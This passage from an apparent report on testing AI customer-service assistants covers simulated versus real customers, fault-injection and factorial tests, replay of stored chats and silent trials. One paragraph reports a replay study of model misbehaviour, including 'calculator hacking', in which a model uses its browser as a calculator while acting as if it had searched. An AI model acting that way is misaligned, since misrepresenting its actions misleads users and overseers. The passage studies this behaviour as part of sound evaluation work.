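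Simulated customers were more cooperative and more talkative than real ones. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o used polite words such as "please" in 49.0% of its messages, and people did so in 15.3%. Simulated customers also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers early, so the assistant did not have to ask for them.

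Zhou and colleagues think this early information helps explain the higher success rates, but Jain and Sandhu (2026) found in *UserProxyBench* that it had little effect. They kept GPT-5.5 as the assistant across 375 business tasks and changed only the simulated user, which moved the average score by 15.2 points. In 24.4% of successful runs, the simulated user broke its own instructions, most often by giving information before the assistant asked, but this saved the assistant only about one tool call. Other differences between simulators probably matter more to the score.

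### The User-Sim Index

To summarise how closely a simulator resembles people, Zhou and colleagues average six scores into a User-Sim Index (USI):

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 describe behaviour. For each habit they cover, such as writing short messages, the score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one. It is 100 if the two are equal. For GPT-4o's short messages, it is 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7. ECE, the expected calibration error, compares the assistant's success rates. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the gap between simulated and human results at each level, and average the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the assistant match people's.

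The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The human scores come from comparing the groups of participants with one another.

| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| D1: style, such as length and politeness | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| D2: how much information, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| D3: uncertainty and questions | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| D4: frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
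| Success rates, 100 × (1 − ECE) | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Eval: ratings of the assistant | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| USI | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Style accounts for about 42% of the difference between 76.0 and 92.7. It includes the use of dashes, which language models use often and which can hardly matter in testing a refund assistant. On success rates, the simulator was only 3.8 points behind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a much lower USI, 60.3, but its success rates matched people's as closely as one group of people matched another. A shop that mainly wants an accurate success rate should therefore look at the success-rate part of the index rather than the total.

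D4 is also less precise than its name suggests, because a program counts words such as "frustrated" or "instead" in all of the customer's messages, whether or not the assistant has just made a mistake.

### Ratings by simulated users

A simulated customer can also fill in a satisfaction survey. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same survey as their participants, about the same conversations. It rated how humanlike the assistant was higher than people did, by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance higher by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the assistant had completed the task.

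People's ratings also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic grader. Participants thought the assistant had succeeded in 70.6% of the runs that the grader failed, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the runs that the grader passed. Some disagreement is inevitable because customers don't know the company's rules. Davis, for example, would be happy with a refund that the policy forbids. Some of τ-bench's gold answers are also wrong. Customer ratings measure satisfaction well but don't reliably show whether the assistant followed the policy, and a simulated customer's ratings may not even measure satisfaction well.

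### Participants in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports the τ-bench experiment that Caban cites. The experiment used GPT-4o as the assistant and first tried four models as the customer on all 115 retail tasks. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

To compare simulated customers with real people, the researchers first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both assistant and customer. They grouped the tasks by number of successes, from zero to five, and chose three from each of the six levels. People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer, each in four of these 18 tasks. There were nine groups of participants, eight with about 40 people and one with 22.

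With American participants, the assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% in the simulation. (The simulated rate was 50.0% by design, because equal numbers of tasks had simulated success rates of 0%, 20% and so on up to 100%.) Whether the simulation overestimated or underestimated success varied with task difficulty. On tasks that had failed all five simulated runs, the assistant succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks that had passed three of the five, it succeeded with 39.0%, below the simulated rate of 60%.

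Chance would produce part of this pattern even if the simulated customers were perfect, because five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty precisely. If tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a task that failed all five runs would pass about 14% of later runs, and one that passed three would pass about 57%. Chance could therefore explain nearly half of the underestimate on the hardest tasks but very little of the overestimate on the moderate ones. The levels were unstable. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level.

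The simulation was less accurate for some groups than for others. The table compares participants aged 18 to 34. The error is the average gap between simulated and human success rates across the six levels. For the reason given above, even a perfect simulator would have an error of about 9 points, so the differences between groups are more informative than the errors themselves.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Error in points | Success with people |
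|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Success rates did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between countries, but they did between the two American dialects. Across all ages, the assistant succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of African American Vernacular English speakers. The simulation's average of 50.0% was therefore close to the rate for Standard American English speakers but more than 10 points too high for African American Vernacular English speakers. The gap was widest among people over 55, although one of the groups in that comparison had only 22 people.

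The assistant more often chose the right action but got a detail wrong with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English. All of the first group were Black and all of the second were white, so the experiment can't separate the effect of dialect from the effects of other differences between the groups.

Giving the simulated customer a nationality does not reliably reduce the error. An Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced it by 7.9 points for Indian participants, but a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi increased it by 8.6 points for Kenyan participants.

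Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones to see who was responsible. They blamed the assistant alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with real customers. Real customers caused 62.2% of the failures in their conversations, for example by misunderstanding something or leaving out part of the request. A developer who reads only simulated failures will see too few of these mistakes, which a better assistant might have caught.

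### Which way the error goes

Both studies found that the assistant usually does better with simulated customers than with people when results are averaged over all tasks. They differ on hard tasks, where Seshadri and colleagues found the opposite.

The mix of tasks probably explains much of this. GPT-4o passes about two-thirds of τ-bench's retail tasks in simulation, so most are not very hard. Zhou and colleagues used every task, so an underestimate on the hardest ones would have had little effect on their average. Seshadri and colleagues chose equal numbers of tasks that always failed and tasks that always passed.

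The choice of simulator matters too. Seshadri and colleagues compared people only with GPT-4o, while the 77.8% in the other study comes from the most lenient of 31 simulators. The domain is a less likely explanation because, although Seshadri and colleagues tested only retail tasks, Zhou and colleagues found broadly similar gaps in retail and airline tasks.

The studies may also have treated confused participants differently. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to discard conversations in which a participant had not played the role properly. In a trial on 51 conversations, the model rejected 15, including six that a researcher considered acceptable. If it removed confused participants, the 63.6% is too high and the true gap is larger.

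For an ordinary mix of requests, a shop should therefore expect a simulated score to be somewhat too high. If it tests only its hardest cases, the score could be too low.

### Role-players and real customers

Neither study measured how well the assistant works with real customers. The participants were paid to play a role, and none of them had a leaking bottle. This could make the assistant's job harder or easier. It could be harder because Davis knows what she bought and why she is unhappy, while a participant has to learn this from a paragraph of instructions and may misread it. It could be easier because a participant who has agreed to finish the task is less likely than Davis to give up when the assistant asks for a postcode a second time.

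Liang Chen studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and users of a Chinese matchmaking service, who could leave without buying. Of these users, 793 paid. A simulator based on Claude received the start of a real conversation and wrote the customer's next message. Another model classified the real and simulated messages on a five-stage scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. A real customer wrote "Busy" where the simulated one asked "How much?" The difference was largest after a sales pitch, when 75.2% of simulated messages showed the customer considering the purchase, compared with 45.3% of real ones. A company that used such a simulator to choose its sales tactics would overestimate how well pressure works.

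Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. Its average error almost disappeared, but it now made eventual buyers too reluctant by 0.19 of a stage and still made non-buyers too keen by 0.10. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error, but it may have worked better than that. Even a perfect simulator would show this pattern, because it can't predict for certain who will pay later. Its best prediction falls between what a future buyer and a future non-buyer would write, so it will seem too reluctant for the buyer and too keen for the non-buyer.

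A similar attempt by Zhou and colleagues failed. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as they wanted, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Newer simulators can also be too argumentative. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had clearly disagreed or agreed with something the user believed. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a disagreement and 8.2% after an agreement. GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back more often after disagreement than after agreement, but its rate after disagreement was 43.4%, about twice the human rate.

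GPT-6 Luna's reaction depended more than real users' did on whether the assistant was right. It disputed 21% of the challenges that a judge model considered correct and 49% of those the judge considered incorrect, compared with 19% and 24% for real users. In 10 of 20 conversations in which the assistant had endorsed a mistaken belief, the simulator corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. These were general chats, not customer service, but the same behavior would matter at a refund desk. If Davis wrongly believes that she has 60 days to return the bottle, a simulated Davis may concede too easily when the assistant corrects her.

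### Simulated colleagues and managers

There is much less evidence about simulated colleagues. The most careful attempt is *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), which gives an assistant a job for one day in a small invented organisation. Across 100 tasks, language models play 482 colleagues, each with a role, goals and a certain amount of authority. In one task, a marketing chief presses a financial analyst to say that a correct figure is wrong before the colleague who can explain it is available. She outranks the analyst but has no authority to order the change.

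Ordinary software controls when the simulated colleagues act and delivers their messages, and some important lines are fixed word for word. A run doesn't count if these scripted events don't happen as planned. This control seems to work, since colleagues broke their private rules in a way that could affect the result in only 2.9% of graded runs.

Barres et al. also replaced the model that played the colleagues with two others and found no significant change in the scores of three assistants. This is encouraging after the swings of 9 and 15 points with simulated customers, but the comparison used only 30 tasks, which may have been too few to detect a difference of several points.

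Nobody has shown that the simulated colleagues behave like real ones. Barres et al. had 54 professionals do the assistant's job, but the colleagues were still simulated and may be more patient or cooperative than people. The professionals rated the tasks' realism 3.8 out of 5 on average. That is useful evidence about the situations, but it can't establish how a real manager would respond to a delay or a refusal.

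*Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) proposes a stricter check. Simulated employees should reproduce how real employees' moods and attitudes vary over time, and react to a policy change as real staff did when their organisation made the same change. Even for simulations that pass, it recommends using them to avoid failed pilots, not to replace pilots.

### Whether better models make better simulators

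More capable models do not reliably simulate customers better. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, newer GPT models tended to score higher on the USI, but other model families showed no such trend. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Huang's results are also mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 adjusted to disagreement in a more human way than GPT-6 Luna did, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 came closer to the human rate of pushback.

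Capability may help more with other kinds of simulation. *SimBench* (2025) tested 45 models on predicting how groups of people respond in surveys and experiments, a different task from playing one impatient customer in a ten-minute conversation. Larger models did better, though even the best were limited.

Training simulators on real customers' chats looks more promising. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), Veyret, Brabant and colleagues at the telecoms company Orange trained small models on 87,677 real support chats. Sixteen co-workers compared the models' conversations with real ones and with GPT-4o-mini's, without knowing which was which. They rated the best small model, which has half a billion parameters, almost as realistic as real customers, and GPT-4o-mini the least realistic. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it rated its own simulated customers more coherent than real ones.

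A program trained to tell the small model's conversations from real ones was still right 97.7% of the time. Veyret and colleagues measured realism but did not test whether the simulator predicts an assistant's success with customers.

A simulator can be useful for choosing between assistants without being lifelike. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier study, SimulatorArena, in which simulated users with detailed profiles ranked assistants much as people did. That study covered only mathematics tutoring and document writing, where the user wants the assistant's help and no company policy restricts that help.

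## Adding the missing conditions to a simulation

A simulated shop with lifelike customers is still too easy a test if its rules are clear, its documents agree and its search always finds the right page. A company can add unclear rules, conflicting documents and failed searches, but it first needs to know how common these are in its own work. Otherwise it may make the test too hard.

### From real cases to a weighted score

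Suppose Mei Davis's shop draws a random sample of 400 recent refund requests. Two employees read each one separately and note which of the four conditions it contains. They shouldn't know how the assistant handled the case, or they may call a rule ambiguous just because the assistant got it wrong. Besides reading the case file, they have to run the assistant's search and look at the results to label retrieval noise, and decide the case again themselves to find failed checks. If 60 of the 400 requests depend on an unclear rule, the estimated share is 15%, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points.

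The shop can learn from complaints and incident reports which faults do the most harm, but not how common each fault is. *Evaluation Blindness* acknowledges that its dataset over-represents severe AI incidents because it relies on public reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, notes that such reports lack "exposure denominators", the number of times the same system ran. Twelve complaints about faulty lids could come from a group of 20 buyers or 20,000. The registry suggests comparing a test's cases with recorded incidents to see which kinds of failure the test leaves out.

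The shop then writes test cases in matched pairs, one clean and one with a fault added. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentPerturb* with 25 tasks from each of two existing tests. They altered the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier work or the description of the tools. In each of these four places, they removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or made something false, which gives 12 kinds of fault. A language model checked that each edit changed only one thing and left the task solvable. If the edit removed a necessary fact, the assistant could still succeed by asking for it. Without such checks, a lower score might only mean that the edit had made the task impossible.

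The average score of ten models fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on tasks from banking, consulting and law, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on tasks with everyday software. False procedures did slightly more damage than any other fault on the professional tasks, while missing information in the user's request was by far the most harmful fault on the software tasks. The models' rankings for robustness on the two tests were almost unrelated. The shop therefore can't rely on someone else's test to estimate the damage.

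Finally, the shop weights the success rates by these shares, as in the earlier calculation that gave 75.75%. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that test developers publish such weighted scores where they can. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) states the assumption behind them, which is that the mix of cases differs between test and workplace but the success rate within each type doesn't. The assumption fails if all the ambiguous test cases are about lids and most of the real ones are about late parcels.

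With 50 test cases of each of the four types in that calculation, the weighted score has a standard error of about 3.0 points. Clean cases account for 70% of the variance because they make up 60% of the shop's work. Another 100 clean cases would reduce the error to about 2.2 points, so a tester who writes only difficult cases gets a less precise forecast. Uncertainty about each type's share of the work matters less, since with a sample of 400 requests it would cause an error of only about 0.9 points on its own.

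### Switching four conditions on and off

A factorial test measures several conditions at once by trying every combination of them. Four conditions that are each on or off give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations.

| Condition | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Policy ambiguity | The policy lists leaking lids as faults | The policy excludes "minor defects" without defining them |
| Contradictory documents | The archive has only the current returns period | An old help page gives a different one |
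| Retrieval noise | The search returns the right notice | Notices about similar bottles crowd the results |
| Verification failure | The reviewer opens the order | The reviewer approves without opening it |

The effect of a condition is the average success rate in the eight combinations where it is on, minus the average in the eight where it is off. With 50 cases per combination, this compares 400 cases with 400 others. If success is near 75%, the standard error is

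√(0.75 × 0.25 / 400 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 400) ≈ 0.031

or about 3 points. An effect has to be about 6 points to be statistically significant, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting one of nearly 9 points. Every case contributes to all four estimates, so 800 cases are enough. Testing one condition at a time with the same precision would take 2,000, made up of 400 clean cases and 400 for each condition.

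The formula assumes 800 different cases. The shop could instead run the same 50 requests in all 16 versions. Comparing each request across versions often gives a more precise result, but that result would depend on just 50 requests, and the shop would need a different formula.

With ambiguity on, the grader accepts several decisions, so a guess is more likely to pass, which partly hides the damage.

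The effects also don't predict the overall success rate at work, because the test turns each condition on half the time, far more often than it occurs there. To predict that rate, the shop should weight the 16 separate success rates by how often each combination of conditions occurs at work. Many combinations will be rare, so rough estimates for them will do little harm.

Researchers already use factorial tests on AI agents. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 64 combinations of four features of an agent's situation, such as whether it could see what its peers did, in 84,540 runs across eight models. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) crossed three levels of rewording with the presence or absence of software faults, such as timeouts. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, succeeded 96.9% of the time with the original wording and 88.1% with the most heavily altered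 wording. Each model's 480 runs covered only 20 tasks, however, so they are weaker evidence about other tasks than runs on 480 different tasks would be.

A company can save effort by testing fewer combinations. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards agency, one or two factors cause most software failures, and three or more cause progressively fewer. Five combinations cover every setting of every pair of the shop's four conditions. One has all four conditions off, and the other four each have a different three on. This works well for ordinary software, where a bad combination tends to fail every time. An assistant may fail only one time in five, so a few cases could miss the problem. Five combinations also can't separate the effects of all the conditions and their pairs.

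### When two mild faults combine

Most tests add one fault at a time. Xu and colleagues changed one input per case, and *DeepStress* (2026), which gives search agents unreliable documents, varied three kinds of unreliability separately. Such tests can miss faults that do serious damage only when combined. These invented figures show how that could happen at Davis's shop.

| | Good search | Noisy search |
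|---|---|---|
| Current policy only | 90% | 86% |
| Outdated policy also in the archive | 87% | 50% |

With a good search, the outdated policy lowers the assistant's success rate by only 3 points, because the assistant usually sees both versions and follows the newer one. With only the current policy in the archive, a noisy search lowers the rate by 4 points. When both faults are present, the noisy search ranks the outdated policy first and drops the current one from the top ten. The success rate then falls to 50%, which is 33 points below the 83% expected from adding the two separate losses.

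The factorial test would easily detect a gap of 33 points, but it could miss a gap of 10, because the standard error for the combined effect of two conditions is about 6 points, twice that of a single condition. The importance of the gap also depends on how often the two faults occur together. If they occur together in 5% of cases, a 33-point gap lowers the shop's overall success rate by about 1.7 points.

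Searches sometimes rank an outdated document far above its replacement. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a security flaw is still unpatched. In a collection of 2,300 documents, vector search finds the report of the flaw but ranks the fix announcement 420th, because it uses different words. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that outdated documents can also cause a model to get questions wrong that it answers correctly without search.

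If the search returns both versions, their order may matter. In *StaleBench* (2026), two models answered about 99% of questions correctly when given only the current version of a fact. With an outdated version added, one model scored 31% when the current version came first and 85% when it came last, next to the question. The other scored 59% and 64% in the same two orders. An outdated policy can therefore cause more errors at the bottom of the list than at the top, so the shop should test the order its own software produces.

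### Questions written from a company's own documents

Writing hundreds of test cases by hand is slow. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the data company Scale AI that writes questions for testing search over a company's documents. The system divides the documents into passages, has a language model infer who would use them, and groups related passages by topic. A model then drafts a question from a few passages and quotes the evidence for the answer. Ordinary software checks that each quote appears word for word in its source, and another model call checks that the quotes support the answer. The system also alters some answerable questions so that the correct response is to ask for clarification, correct a false assumption or say that the documents contain no answer.

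Sharma and colleagues measure coverage in several ways. One is the variety of the questions, sorted into 32 combinations of purpose, number of files and number of steps. If p is the share of questions in each of n combinations, the score is

−Σ p log p ÷ log n

which is 1 when the questions are spread evenly and 0 when they are all of one kind. With four kinds, a 70/10/10/10 split scores 0.68. The same formula measures how evenly the questions represent different users. Two other measures are the share of topic clusters with no question at all, and the share of documents that belong to at least one cluster with five or more questions.

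The table compares CoverSynth's questions (first figure) with an existing set (second figure). Three of the collections came with their existing questions. Another generator, MiRAGE, wrote the existing questions for the legal files and the regulations.

| Collection | Variety | Clusters with no question | Documents covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseRAG-Bench wiki pages | 0.88 / 0.70 | 0% / 54% | 96% / 86% |
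| Law firm files | 0.89 / 0.59 | 0% / 59% | 76% / 99% |
| IBM support notes | 0.91 / 0.41 | 18% / 31% | 87% / 54% |
| US federal regulations | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0% / 44% | 100% / 28% |
| Fictional company policies (RepLiQA) | 0.77 / 0.35 | 2% / 57% | 98% / 67% |

CoverSynth did better on every measure except the coverage of the law firm's documents. Part of its lead on the wiki pages may come from having 150 questions, while the existing set had 53. That can't explain the results for the support notes and company policies, where the existing sets were much larger.

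Its questions were also harder. On RepLiQA, all nine search systems cited every necessary document for 91% of the human-written questions but only 12% of the generated ones. (The paper's abstract mentions 12 systems, but its methods and results describe nine.) A test that every system passes doesn't help anyone choose between them. However, 72 of the 100 answerable generated questions needed more than one document, and harder questions aren't necessarily more realistic.

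Among the altered questions in the RepLiQA set, Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, recognised all nine false assumptions but only 42% of the 12 questions that lacked a necessary detail. In Davis's case, an assistant with the same weakness might answer a question about "the steel bottle" without asking which size. These rates are rough because each collection in the detailed analysis had only 2 to 13 questions of each kind.

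The gold evidence also needs checking, because a strong model given only the quoted passages answered between 70% and 97% of the questions correctly, depending on the collection. Sharma and colleagues did not test whether the questions resemble what real users ask. The shop could use such a system to fill gaps in its test, but it should still take the shares from its sample of real requests.

### Scenarios written from a map of the rules

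Some companies care most about legal requirements. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, generate scenarios from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, rules and measures. For a bank, the ontology might link a compliance analyst to the rule that cash transactions above $10,000 must be reported. The system would then write cases above and below that amount.

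Their experiment compared four ways of prompting a model to write scenarios: with only a job title and industry, with a set of user personas, with loose text from the ontology, and with the structured ontology. Each method produced three sets of 30 scenarios for each of five combinations of industry and country, 1,800 scenarios in total. A language model judged how many of 125 legal requirements the scenarios covered and whether they exposed 25 faults planted in an assistant.

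| Model received | Requirements covered | Faults exposed when run |
|---|---|---|
| Job title and industry | 41% | 48% |
| Personas | 33% | 53% |
| Loose text | 45% | 57% |
| Structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The ontology clearly beat the personas on coverage, and the same pattern appeared with two other models. Its lead over the job title and the loose text was not statistically significant, and the ontology did not help expose faults. A company that already has its rules in plain text may therefore gain little coverage by building an ontology. The evidence also isn't independent, because one person wrote both the ontology and the checklist of requirements, and Tuan founded the company that sells the platform.

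Other parts of the paper are proposals, including a signed "Trust Certificate" for each version of an assistant and a gate that blocks uncertified versions from deployment. The certificate would require 95% coverage of the rules, about twice what the best method achieved. The introduction credits the gate with catching a real error at a Vietnamese bank, where an assistant missed two matches with a UN sanctions list because a setting removed the accents from names. Later sections, however, describe the gate as a proposed design.

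### Invented, anonymised and stored cases

A test can use invented cases, real ones with identifying details removed, or stored records as they are.

| | Invented | Anonymised | Stored unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Limited by what the designer includes | High, but some clues disappear | Highest |
| Privacy | No customer's data | Some risk that a person is recognisable | Needs permission and restricted access |
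| Known answers | Fixed in advance | Past decisions, which need review | Past decisions, which need review |
| Ageing | Consistent, but may drift from current work | Goes out of date with rules and products | Same, and linked records may disappear |

Anonymising a case can change its right answer. Removing Davis's name doesn't affect the answer, but without the dates, nobody can tell whether she is within the returns period. Shifting all her dates by the same number of days preserves the time between purchase and return, though it could put the purchase under a different policy.

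In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a test at OpenAI that used about 1.3 million stored, real ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They deleted everything after a randomly chosen user message in each conversation, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often the replies contained any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

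The forecasts were informative but imprecise. In 13 comparisons where the frequency of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of change 12 times, and OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts did so seven times. But when the researchers averaged over all 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4, replay did no better than forecasting no change from the previous model. The worst forecast, for "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. In this behaviour, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the 21-fold error to differences between the test software and the live product, and estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

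Replayed conversations also look like real use. When asked directly, a model classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of live conversations and at least 98.9% of traditional test runs.

Public chats from 2023 and 2024 gave less accurate predictions than recent conversations, with an average error of 2.44-fold against 1.75-fold. Privacy rules also affect which cases are available. OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve models. The researchers also left out business accounts and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. Excluding conversations with attachments at Davis's shop would remove every customer who sent a photograph of a leaking lid.

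### Why old replies don't fit a new assistant

The customer's replies in a stored conversation are all to the old assistant. Suppose the old assistant asked Davis whether she wanted a refund or a new lid, and she wrote "refund". If a new assistant asks for the size of the bottle instead, "refund" no longer makes sense as a reply, and the record doesn't show whether she would have checked the label, guessed or given up. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this problem context mismatch.

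One way around it is to score each reply separately, always showing the new assistant the old conversation up to that point. This can make the new assistant look better than it is. *CONFETTI* (2025), which tests assistants this way, warns that the correct earlier steps act as examples for the later ones. At work, an assistant that forgot to ask for the bottle's size would have to continue without it.

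Williams and colleagues replay only one reply per conversation and acknowledge that this may miss how users adapt to a new model. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. That is reassuring for estimating how often a model misbehaves, but completing a refund depends much more on what the customer says next. The shop could have a simulated customer continue the conversation, which would reintroduce the errors of simulated customers, or wait for a trial with real ones.

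### Faults that nobody thought of

Testers can plant only the faults they can imagine. Few would have planted the missing accents that misled the Vietnamese bank's assistant, and a test with invented names might never have exposed them. This seriously limits any score based on planted faults, including a weighted one.

Starting from real cases reduces the problem. The employees who label the shop's requests should have a category for trouble that fits none of the four conditions. If they find no such trouble in 300 randomly chosen requests, the shop can be 95% confident that it affects less than about 1% of all requests (roughly 3 divided by 300). But this estimate covers only trouble that a reader of the file would notice, and an unwritten rule may leave no trace in the file.

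Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million. To estimate how often such rare failures happen, they suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for this oversampling.

A test with an incomplete list of faults can still produce firm results. If the assistant repeatedly follows an outdated policy in a realistic case, it has a weakness that the shop should fix, whatever else the test omits. The shop can also compare two assistants on the same faults, or check whether deleting the old help page raises success from 50% to 86%. A good score supports only the conclusion that the assistant copes with the listed faults at the rates used in the test. The shop needs a trial on live cases to look for faults missing from the list.

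## Silent trials and limited live trials

The safest trial on live cases is a silent trial, also called shadow mode, in which the assistant works on each case but the staff who decide it can't see the assistant's output. Mei Davis asks for her refund, an employee handles it as usual, and the assistant's recommendation goes into a log. If the results are good, the shop can move to a limited live trial, in which some employees use the assistant on some cases.

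### Running a silent trial

The shop first fixes the model version, the instructions and the search settings. If any of these changes during the trial, the results will combine data from two different systems. The archive will keep changing, as it would in normal use, so the log should record which documents the assistant retrieved for each case.

The assistant then receives each request when the employee does, with only the information available at that moment, because a note that the employee adds after speaking to Davis might reveal the answer. Lookup tools work normally, but the shop has to disable tools that issue refunds or send messages. The log should include every case that the assistant failed to process, because leaving those out would make the assistant look more reliable than it is.

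Once the employee has decided, the shop compares her decision with the assistant's. Where they differ, a reviewer reads both without knowing which is the employee's and judges whether the policy allows each one. The reviewer should also check some cases where the decisions match, since the employee and the assistant may both have missed the notice about faulty lids. Later events, such as a complaint, are also useful evidence, but only about what the employee did. If she refunds Davis and the assistant would have offered a new lid, nobody finds out how Davis would have reacted to the lid.

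The shop should decide before the trial which results would end it. Otherwise, a manager who likes the assistant can explain away each error as it appears. Suppose the rule is to stop if the first 100 cases include three or more serious errors. An assistant that makes a serious error in 5% of cases would fail this test 88% of the time, and one that makes a serious error in 1% of cases would fail it 8% of the time.

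Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, followed this order at a New York cancer hospital. Their model examines images of lung tumours for signs of a mutation that affects the choice of treatment. They used 374 earlier samples to choose the scores at which the hospital could skip a rapid genetic test, then ran the model on new samples as they arrived. Its AUC was 0.890, almost the same as the 0.896 on the earlier samples. (The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) They report that the model reduced rapid tests by up to 43%, but they calculated this from the tests the hospital could have skipped, since a silent trial doesn't change what staff do.

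### What live cases expose

A silent trial can reveal faults in how a model connects to its workplace. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) lists several things that a silent trial checks and a test on stored records may not, including whether the necessary data arrives reliably, how much is missing, and whether delays or the number of alerts make the system impractical.

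*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at a Toronto children's hospital that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on stored images but 0.50 on 523 kidneys in the silent trial, where it classified every kidney as needing surgery.

The new patients were younger, and more of the affected kidneys were on the right side, so the researchers first adjusted the model for age and side, which barely helped. The main cause was the image format. The stored images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to about 0.85. Kwong and colleagues had found this solution using the same 523 kidneys, so they retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 others, where the AUC was at least 0.91. Davis's shop should also run a second silent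 trial on new cases after any important repair, because cases used to fix a system are no longer a fair test of it.

Silent trials can also help an organisation choose settings. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran a system on 13,802 chest X-rays at seven English hospital trusts. The system can report 124 kinds of finding, and the hospitals had to decide which ones should move an X-ray up the queue. Using all 41 high-priority findings would have moved up 38% of the X-rays and caught 97.3% of known cancers. A shorter list of 32 findings would have moved up 22% of the X-rays and caught 95.9% of known cancers.

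The known cancers came from a separate set of 1,282 stored cases, because two months was too short to learn which of the new patients had cancer. That set excluded cancers that the original X-ray report had missed, so the system might catch a smaller share of all cancers than of those in the set. A shop might also need to add stored cases for rare outcomes, such as fraud that comes to light months later.

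Medicine has the most developed practice of silent trials but no common standard for them. A 2026 review by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues covers 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the review found huge variation in methods, no formal guidelines, and some trials relying on measures that were not clinically useful. Many medical products also reach the market without published trials. HealthDay (2026) reports that only 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States were linked to a registered prospective trial.

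### What 300 cases without an error can establish

Suppose the silent trial covers 300 requests and reviewers find no serious error. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the true rate of serious errors were about 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 cases would be 5%. A shop that sees none can therefore be 95% confident that its rate is below about 1%. The rule of three gives the same limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases. At 40,000 requests a year, the shop could still have up to 400 serious errors. To lower the limit to 0.1%, it would need 3,000 cases without a serious error.

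The rule assumes that each case is separate evidence. If the 300 requests come in groups of ten about the same product, the assistant may get a whole group right or wrong together. The number of independent cases they are worth is

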